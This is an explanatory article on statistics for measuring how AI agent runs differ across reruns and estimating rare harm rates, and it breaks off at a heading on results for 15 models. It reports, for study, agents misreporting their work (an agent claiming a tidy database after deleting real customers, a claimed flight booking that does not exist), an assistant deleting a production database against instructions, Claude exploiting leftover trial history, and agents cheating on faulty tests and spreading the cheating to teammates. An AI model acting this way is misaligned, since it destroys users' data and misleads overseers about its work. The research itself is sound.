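# Measuring the spread of AI agent trajectories across reruns as a safety signal

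## What changes when an AI agent runs the same task again

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a tool carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Tools include command lines, web browsers and database connections, so an agent can change things outside the conversation, and some of those changes are hard to undo. An agent given the same task twice rarely takes the same path. Researchers therefore run agents repeatedly on fixed tasks and measure how much the runs differ. This matters for safety because a harmful action may turn up in only one run out of thousands.

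An AI agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and turns the model's text into actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who build tests, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on, from files to live websites. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with model outputs, actions and the environment's responses in order. A judge, usually another language model, labels the run harmful or harmless.

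### One task, three runs

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in its customer database and forbids it to remove any real customer. Engineers restore the same copy of the database before each run and change nothing else.

In the first run, the agent looks for customer entries that share an email address, compares each pair with the order history, and merges 200 duplicates. In the second, it writes a buggy merging script, tries several times to fix it, and runs out of steps without changing the database. The third run starts much like the first, but the agent matches customers by surname and postcode. It mistakes members of the same family for duplicates, deletes the records of 300 real customers, and reports that the database is now tidy.

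A judge that read only the closing messages would pass both the first and third runs. Anthropic makes the same point with the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say in its last message that it booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

### Where the differences come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is exp(z(i)/T) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so lower-scoring tokens are drawn more often.

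Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, simplified to one token each, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores stay fixed and only the temperature changes:

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
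| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The last row matters most for safety, because the agent's chance of denying the request rises from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen with no change to the model. Other settings can remove that option. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and discards the rest. At temperature 1.0, the first three steps in the table already add up to 0.98, so the agent never denies the request.

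A pseudo-random number generator produces these draws, and they repeat exactly when the starting seed, model, context and arithmetic are the same. At temperature 0, the software makes no draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. Even so, nearly all services return different text for identical requests.

Rounding can change a model's calculations when an agent repeats a task. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the changes in order to batch size, a better explanation than the common one that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch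 depends on traffic. That size affects the order in which the chip adds up each request's numbers, so other users' requests can change the last digits of the results.

Thinking Machines sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of additions the same regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. This change slowed the model, and a separate workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of the change.

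Such rounding errors can change the chosen token only where the two leading candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all of them among the 4.3% with the narrowest gap between the top two candidates. Although such changes are rare, they can affect a large share of complete answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training to widen the gaps reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. At temperatures above 0, the same numerical effects shift the probabilities used to sample tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports negligible shifts for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8.

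The environment also causes differences between runs. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that web pages change between runs and services return different responses. Real websites also have rate limits and run experiments that show different visitors different pages. Timing can affect the result even when everything else stays the same. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) describes a test without a model, in which a program replays a fixed list of tool calls while a local service applies each write after a delay of 0 to 250 milliseconds. A check made before the write is applied returns the old data. In the database example, a slow query could likewise exceed the scaffold's time limit in one run and trigger a retry that doesn't occur in the others.

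Engineers can remove part of this variation. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, gave every task the same eight-hour limit, and leading models then rarely or never ran out of time. Its maintainers also require fresh trials whenever the agent's environment changes. An environment can change unintentionally, because the outside software it depends on may be updated after the benchmark is released. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, lists this among the defects that benchmarks accumulate. Leftovers from earlier runs can also distort results. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history of previous trials. Runs that share leftovers are not independent, so a hundred of them may provide much less information than a hundred clean ones.

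Finally, the judge can introduce differences of its own, since a language model may label the same trajectory harmful once and harmless the next time. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids this by using 82 Python programs that give the same verdict whenever the final state is the same. This works when a program can detect the harm. A program can easily detect a deleted customer record, but recognising a misleading report usually requires a model or a person.

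### How an early difference grows

The model computes each token from the text before it, including the tokens it has already generated. Hydari and Iqbal describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, one changed token alters the probabilities of all later tokens in the same message. In the outer loop, a changed message leads to a different action, the environment returns a different result, and that result enters the context for every later step. As an example of a small change with large effects, they give a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another.

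Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave an agent the same programming task twice at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a widely used web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. After the first continuation, the agent searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. After the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

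Many differences between runs have no effect. For example, two runs can word a plan differently and issue the same command. A difference becomes important when it changes an action, as it did in the invented example when the agent chose its rule for matching customers.

### Outcome, path and severity

"Spread" can refer to how much runs differ in outcome, in the path they take or in the severity of harm. Runs can differ a lot in one of these and little in another. For example, the second and third database runs both fail, but the severity of the harm differs enormously. The first and third take similar paths, although the first succeeds and the third fails.

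In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure outcomes, paths and severity separately. For outcomes, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For paths, they compare how often each type of action occurs and, separately, the order of the actions. For severity, they weight the worst violation in each run at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so that an unintended DELETE command counts as a worse failure than a harmless sorting error.

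A high consistency score is not evidence of safety, because an agent that deletes customer records in every run is perfectly consistent. Varied paths are not evidence of danger either. Anthropic advises testers to grade what an agent produced rather than its exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look good on average. The incidents they cite include one in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

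### Starting over or starting from the middle

A full rerun starts the task from the beginning with the same settings. Branch resampling restores the situation at a chosen point partway through a recorded trajectory and samples new continuations from there. Branch resampling is common in training, where *BranPO* (2026) uses it to compare good and bad continuations of the same opening.

The two procedures estimate different quantities. Suppose engineers restart the third database run just after the agent has settled on surname and postcode, and 40 of 100 continuations delete customers. The 40% estimates the probability of harm given that opening. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the average over fresh continuations is an unbiased estimate of this conditional quantity, provided that the restart restores the state and the continuations come from the same model. The probability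 of harm from the start also depends on how often the agent reaches that point. If it does so in one run out of 500, this route leads to harm in 0.4 × 1/500 of runs, or one in 1,250. Other routes may add to this rate.

Restoring the situation is hard because it includes the database contents, open sessions, the clock and anything else that can affect later steps. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studied archived failures from AppWorld, a test environment for agents. Whether a replay counted as faithful depended on what the check compared, and the original checks omitted some relationships in the stored state. Branches that start from a slightly wrong state estimate the probability of harm in a situation that never occurred.

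### Harm rate, pass@k and pass^k

The harm rate is the probability that one run under stated conditions contains a harmful action. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, specify these conditions as the model, decoding settings, prompt, environment and judge. Changing any of them can change the rate.

The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is called pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is called pass^k. Suppose the database agent succeeds in 90% of runs, fails harmlessly in 9.8% and deletes customers in 0.2%. For three independent runs, pass@3 is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and pass^3 is 0.9³, or about 73%. Neither measure distinguishes harmless failures from deletions. Pass@k suits tasks where one good attempt is enough, but it is a poor measure of damage because a later success does not restore the customers that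 an earlier run deleted. With a harm rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one deletion in 500 runs is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate pass^k and pass@k for each task and then average across tasks. They estimate a task's pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded, and pass@k as the share with at least one success. Seven successes in ten runs give a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%, and a pass@3 of 119/120. Averaging the success rates first would give the wrong result. For example, an agent that always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on another has an average success rate of 75%. Cubing that average gives 42%, but the true pass^3 is the mean of 100% and 12.5%, about 56%.

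### Three uses of reruns

One use of reruns is to put error bars on a score. Most published benchmark results come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues call this practice unsound, after finding that the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run they looked at. A single run per task allows a rough margin of error, calculated from the variation across tasks, but it cannot show how much of that variation comes from differences between tasks and how much from differences between runs of the same task.

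Reruns may also help predict which tasks an agent will fail. A single run is almost useless for this because it yields only one success or failure per task. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks can get the same score as one that solves every task half the time, and only reruns can distinguish them. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but could not identify such tasks for the second.

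The most demanding use of reruns is to estimate the probability of harm. Lin and colleagues object that current safety tests do not distinguish the trajectory an agent happened to produce from the trajectories it could produce. If the harm rate is one in a thousand, a single run shows no harm 99.9% of the time, almost as often as for an agent that never does harm. Tests at temperature 0 can also miss unsafe behaviour when the deployed agent samples its tokens, because they follow only the most likely choices and unsafe behaviour tends to lie among the unlikely ones.

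Estimating harm also requires a more accurate judge. Suppose one run in a thousand is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in a hundred. In 10,000 runs, there would be about 100 false alarms and 10 real cases, so someone would have to read the flagged trajectories to get a reliable count. The same number of runs can also be enough for one purpose but too few for another. Running each of 500 tasks 20 times gives a well-measured average score and a fair idea of which tasks are unreliable, but the company with the customer database would have only 20 of those 10,000 runs in which a deletion could show up on its own task.

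## What a given number of reruns can show about a rare harm

Suppose the company runs its database agent 20 times on the merging task and no run deletes a real customer. If each run independently causes this harm with probability p, the probability that n runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that deletes customers in 13.9% of its runs would still complete 20 runs without a deletion about 5% of the time, so this test can't rule out a very dangerous agent.

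### The rule of three

If n independent runs contain no harm, the usual 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The limit is the harm rate p at which n runs would contain no harm only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in a series of operations.

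Excluding a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a test finds nothing at a given true rate. The calculations concern single prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for agent runs:

| True harm rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
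|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The 520 and 2,100 columns match the sizes of two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and the Chinese subset of SafetyBench. Tests of that size work well for harms that occur once in a hundred runs but are nearly useless for harms that occur once in 10,000. Kaur also compares how well a clean result distinguishes a given harm rate from half that rate. A clean result on 520 prompts favours 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

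Testers can use the rule to decide how many runs they need. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that records whether an agent does damage, sets its number of runs on the basis that a claim that damage occurs in under 1% of runs needs a few hundred clean runs in each condition. Such a plan works only if the agent is much safer than the limit. If the true harm rate is 1 in 100,000, 30,000 runs still have a 26% chance of including a harmful one, and a single harmful run raises the upper limit from 3/n, or 1 in 10,000, to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300.

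The limit is also not an estimate of the harm rate. An agent with 300 clean runs has a limit of 1%, and one with 30,000 has a limit of 0.01%, but the first agent isn't necessarily a hundred times more dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations as a precaution can backfire. A company that did this might reject a safer agent merely because it was newer and had fewer runs.

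### Measuring the rate itself

Comparing two versions of an agent usually requires estimating the harm rate, p, of each. The natural estimate is the number of harmful runs divided by the total number of runs, n. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing that by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(np)). If p is 1 in 10,000, a relative error of 10% requires 0.9999/(0.0001 × 0.01) runs, or about a million. At ten minutes per run, one after another, that would take 19 years.

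For rare harms, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful runs. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 harmful runs, however rare they are. Running an agent 30,000 times could rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, but if that were the true rate, only three runs would be harmful on average, and the relative error would be 58%.

The same limit applies to the data researchers use to check more sophisticated methods. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling, which draws from a model that gives harmful answers more often and reweights the results. To check the estimates, they counted harmful answers among 10,000 ordinary samples per request. For a request with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that count has a relative error of 100%.

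### From one run to many uses

If each use independently has the same risk p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is close to Np, the expected number of harms, while Np is small, but falls further below it as Np grows. Angell and colleagues equate the chance with the expected number in a footnote about a million uses a day at a risk of one in a million. The expected number of harms there is one a day, but the chance of at least one in a day is 63%.

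Combining this formula with the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the chance of any harm in N further runs after n clean test runs, which is 1 − 0.05^(N/n). If the company deploys the agent for as many runs as it tested, the limit is 95%, so the test rules out almost nothing. Lowering the limit to 5% takes about 58 clean test runs for every deployed run.

An average rate can also hide tasks with much higher rates. Suppose the agent does harm in 10% of runs on one task in 1,000 and never on the others. Its average harm rate is 1 in 10,000, so a customer who uses it 50 times would seem to have a 0.5% chance of harm. But if each customer repeats a single task 50 times, those with the dangerous task have a 99.5% chance and the rest have none.

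Angell and colleagues found large differences of this kind in single replies from five small open models. They sent each model 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times each at temperature 1.0. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once at temperature 0, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. Over the 10,000 attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%, so more than four fifths of the requests produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

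### Reruns of one task are not new tasks

If one task in 1,000 is dangerous, a random selection of 100 tasks includes no dangerous task 90% of the time, and rerunning those 100 tasks won't reveal the danger, however many times it is done. How well a clean record supports a safety claim therefore depends on which tasks the claim covers. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

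The rule of three still holds for the average harm rate over a fixed set of tasks, each run equally often, even if some tasks are more dangerous than others. For a given average, uneven rates make seeing no harm less likely, so the rule's upper limit is, if anything, too high. The limit is too low for the wider population of tasks, because the sample may have missed the dangerous ones.

Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, which here are tasks. If each task is run m times, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for the same number of independent runs. This factor is called the design effect. For 100 tasks with ten runs each and ρ = 0.5,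 it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs give about as precise an average as 182 independent runs. Even unlimited reruns of these 100 tasks would not give a more precise average than 200 independent runs.

Applying the rule of three to 182 runs would raise the upper limit from 0.3% to 1.6%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 1.0%, still more than three times the limit for independent runs.

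Measured correlations vary widely. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. The correlation of success between runs on the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an experiment on errors in an agent's own memory, found a correlation of only 0.077 over 36 facts with ten runs each. Even this gave a design effect of 1.69, which raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164. Neither study measured the correlation of harm, which could be quite different.

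Mustahsan and colleagues also show why new tasks usually improve the estimate of an average score more than reruns do. The variance of the average is the between-task variance divided by the number of tasks, plus the within-task variance divided by the total number of runs. If there are 400 runs and the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, running 100 tasks four times each gives a 68% smaller standard error than running ten tasks 40 times each. Only reruns of a particular task, such as the company's, improve the estimate of that task's harm rate.

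Published safety results often omit the information needed for these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, but the card gave only the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information about dependence.

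### When one run affects another

Deployed agents may share files, messages or memory, so harm in one run can make harm in another more likely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid told the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

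These teams produced their own records, so agents that saw cheats may have been working on problems where cheating was easier. Vaid therefore also planted records. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. The starting rate was higher here partly because agents were told, in one sentence, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which was enough to make many agents working alone cheat.

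In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect depended on the task and the model. On the second problem in these networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

A test that starts every run from a clean state would miss this spread, even if it measured the harm rate of isolated runs perfectly. Dependence between runs also changes how harms cluster, even when the average rate is the same. With 10,000 independent runs and a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company should expect one harmful run and would almost never see ten. If harms came in bursts of 100, it would have about a 99% chance of seeing none and a 1% chance of seeing 100.

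Repeated attempts by one agent can be linked too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start the agent ten times at each stage, and every attempt fails. These results give 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task in deployment stays below 1% over at least 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the beginning, but over only ten if it keeps its progress.

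They also show that calculations based on average rates can be wrong when the stages of an attack share a hidden cause. Suppose a leaked password is available on 1% of days, and both stages of a two-stage attack succeed on those days and fail on all others. Testing the stages on separate days would give a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000, but the agent completes the attack on 1 day in 100.

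### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume that someone can tell harmful runs from harmless ones. When harm is rarer than in the earlier example, most flags are false even if the judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless runs instead of 1%. If the true harm rate is 0.01% and the judge catches every harmful run, a million runs give 100 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Ten of every eleven flags are then false, and the raw count is eleven times the true number of harmful runs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that with the same false-positive rate, about half the flags are false even when violations are ten times as common.

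Asking the judge to rate the same answer again helps little. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge the same answers ten times each. On the half of the test where right and wrong answers were equally common, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes.

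Testers can instead label some runs by hand and use those labels to correct the total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If f is the false-positive rate and s is the share of harmful runs that the judge flags, the true rate is (flagged share − f)/(s − f). In the example, this is (0.11% − 0.1%)/(100% − 0.1%), or about 0.01%.

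However, the formula needs a very precise value of f. If f is really 0.09%, the true harm rate is twice as high, and if it is 0.11%, there may be no harm at all. Measuring f to within 10% would take about 100,000 hand-labelled harmless runs, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the harm rate. With few labels, the formula can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

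Reading every flagged run is a better use of human time when harm is rare. In the example, people would read 1,100 runs out of a million and could remove nearly all the false alarms. Vaid used a similar procedure, in which readers who did not know the experimental condition checked every flagged submission. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. After the detector was revised, at least 99.4% were correct in the next six experiments. But the readers were themselves language models, so they may have shared some mistakes that human readers would catch.

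Checking flagged runs can't recover harmful runs that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which a judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs helps, but the rule of three applies to that sample too. If people read 3,000 unflagged runs and find no harm, up to 0.1% of the rest could still be harmful. In a million runs, that would be up to about 1,000 missed cases, ten times as many as the judge found.

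Testers can also show the judge trajectories they know to be harmful and count how many it catches. If it catches only a fifth, and catches the same share of real cases, n runs without a flag put an upper limit of 15/n on the harm rate instead of 3/n. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes 150,000 runs.

### Average severity in the worst runs

A harm rate counts deleting one customer's data the same as deleting a whole database. Expected shortfall accounts for severity by averaging it over the worst fraction α of runs. It equals q, the severity at which that fraction begins, plus 1/α times the average excess over q across all runs, where runs below q have an excess of zero. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), which calls this measure CVaR, shows that when q is fixed, any error in the average excess is also divided by α. For the worst 1 in 10,000 runs, this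 multiplies the error by 10,000.

Estimating expected shortfall takes even more data than estimating the harm rate because only the worst runs contribute, and their severity may vary enormously. Suppose the database agent deletes customers in 1 run in 10,000. In 99% of these harmful runs it deletes 300 customers, and in the other 1% it deletes three million. The expected shortfall for the worst 1 in 10,000 runs is then about 30,000 customers, and almost all of it comes from runs that occur once in a million. A capped severity scale, such as the weights from 0.25 to 1 that Rabanser and colleagues use, reduces the influence of these rare runs but could give a loss of 300 customers the same score as a loss of three million.

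With 30,000 runs, the company would see about three harmful runs and have a 97% chance of seeing none of the largest deletions. In that case, it would probably estimate the average loss at 300 customers, a hundredth of the true figure. With a million runs, it could measure the harm rate to within about 10% but would still have a 37% chance of seeing none of the largest deletions.

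## How far trajectories spread in full reruns of benchmark tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues recorded 60,000 trajectories by running six coding agents, built from three models and two scaffolds, on the same 500 tasks. The tasks come from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a reported bug in a real software project and automated tests then check the code. Each agent attempted every task ten times at the temperature its model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0. The average trajectory contained about 31 tool calls.

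Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized open model, and DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training on coding. Devstral-2, from the French company Mistral, is larger and also specialises in coding. The researchers wrote nano-agent, a minimal scaffold, themselves. The other scaffold, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train the model.

### Scores from 120 rounds

A round is one attempt at all 500 tasks, and its score is the share of tasks the agent solved. Across the twelve combinations of agent and temperature, the gap between the best and worst of ten rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6 percentage points, which is the variation mentioned earlier. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4%.

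The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of rounds, because more rounds give more chances of an extreme score. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap averages about three standard deviations over ten rounds and five over 100. The standard deviation is therefore the better measure of spread. The table lists it in percentage points, next to the value that independent coin tosses would produce.

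| Model and scaffold | Mean score, recommended temperature | Standard deviation: observed / coin tosses | Mean score, temperature 0 | Standard deviation: observed / coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 / 1.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 / 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 / 1.9 | 22.3% | 1.8 / 1.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 / 2.1 | 20.4% | 1.0 / 1.8 |
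| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 / 2.1 | 19.2% | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 / 2.2 | 63.8% | 1.6 / 2.1 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 / 2.1 | 35.4% | 1.7 / 2.1 |

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more repeatable. The observed standard deviation stayed the same or rose for all six agents, and DeepSWE-preview's score also fell by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

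The scaffold mattered far more than the choice of round. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. The scaffolds differ in many ways, including their tool-call limits, which are 500 for nano-agent and 100 for R2E-Gym.

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, two rounds by the same agent would differ by at least two points about 35% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that many published improvements of two or three points may be noise. They calculate that each agent needs 2(2.8σ/Δ)² rounds, where σ is the standard deviation, for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of Δ points at the 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine rounds per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 runs.

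### Comparison with coin tosses

If an agent had the same chance p of solving every task and its attempts were independent, the standard deviation of its score over 500 tasks would be √(p(1 − p)/500). For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, p is 0.344, so the formula gives 2.1 points, compared with an observed 1.5. Ten rounds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the true value here could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7. But all twelve observed values are below the corresponding values from the formula, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

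This is because tasks differ in difficulty. A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the variation between rounds. If task i has success probability pᵢ, the variance of the score is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by 500, and this is largest when all the probabilities are equal. The ratio of observed to coin-toss variance estimates 1 − ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation between runs of the same task. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, (1.5/2.1)² is about 0.5, so roughly half the variance in success comes from differences between tasks.

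Its results over several attempts fit this explanation. The agent solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If all tasks had been equally difficult, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The agent failed all five attempts on about 47% of tasks and had mixed results on about 37%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent had mixed results on 27%. Retrying helped most at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks in one attempt and 60.3% at least once in five.

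An agent's score can stay fairly stable across reruns while the set of tasks it solves changes a lot. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the standard deviation of 1.5 points is 7.5 of the 500 tasks, so the variance in the number of solved tasks is about 56. If results on different tasks are independent, two rounds disagree on twice that number of tasks on average, or about 112, while their totals typically differ by only about ten. The set of tasks with harmful runs could change in the same way while the average harm rate hardly changed.

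### When trajectories part

Bjarnason and colleagues also located the first token at which two trajectories of the same task differed. The split usually came within the first few percent of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, its median position was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding positions were the ninth token and the 32nd. Removing random sampling by setting the temperature to 0 thus delayed the split by a few dozen tokens in trajectories many thousands of tokens long.

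This measure counts any difference in wording, even one that changes no command, so it shows how soon trajectories can start to differ but not when the agents began to act differently. The researchers expect longer tasks to produce more variation because early differences have more time to grow, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths. Both scaffolds kept the entire conversation in the model's context. Many deployed agents summarise older material to save space, and differences between summaries could add to the spread.

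### Measuring paths and costs

Rabanser and colleagues compare the actions in different runs of the same task by frequency and by order. For frequency, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ΣP log₂(P/M) + ½ΣQ log₂(Q/M), where P and Q are the shares of each action type in two runs and M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no action type in common. For order, they divide the edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other) by the length of the longer sequence. They average each measure over all pairs of runs of the same task, then over tasks, and subtract the result from 1.

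Suppose the database agent makes three short runs. In the first, it backs up the data, searches for duplicates, merges them and reports. In the second, it searches before backing up but otherwise does the same. In the third, it follows the order of the first run but deletes records instead of merging them.

| Pair of runs | Difference in frequencies | Difference in order |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 0.50 |
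| First and third | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second and third | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The averages give a frequency consistency of 0.83 and an order consistency of 0.50. With two successes in three runs, the success rate p is 2/3, so outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², is 0.11. The example also shows that path measures are a poor substitute for a measure of harm, because under the order measure, swapping the backup and the search in the first run is twice as large a change as replacing the merge with a deletion.

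Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of resources such as money, time and requests varies between runs. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean. They average these ratios and raise e to minus the result. If the three database runs cost $0.80, $1.00 and $1.20, the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, and the consistency of cost alone is e^(−0.2), or 0.82.

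### Results for 15 models

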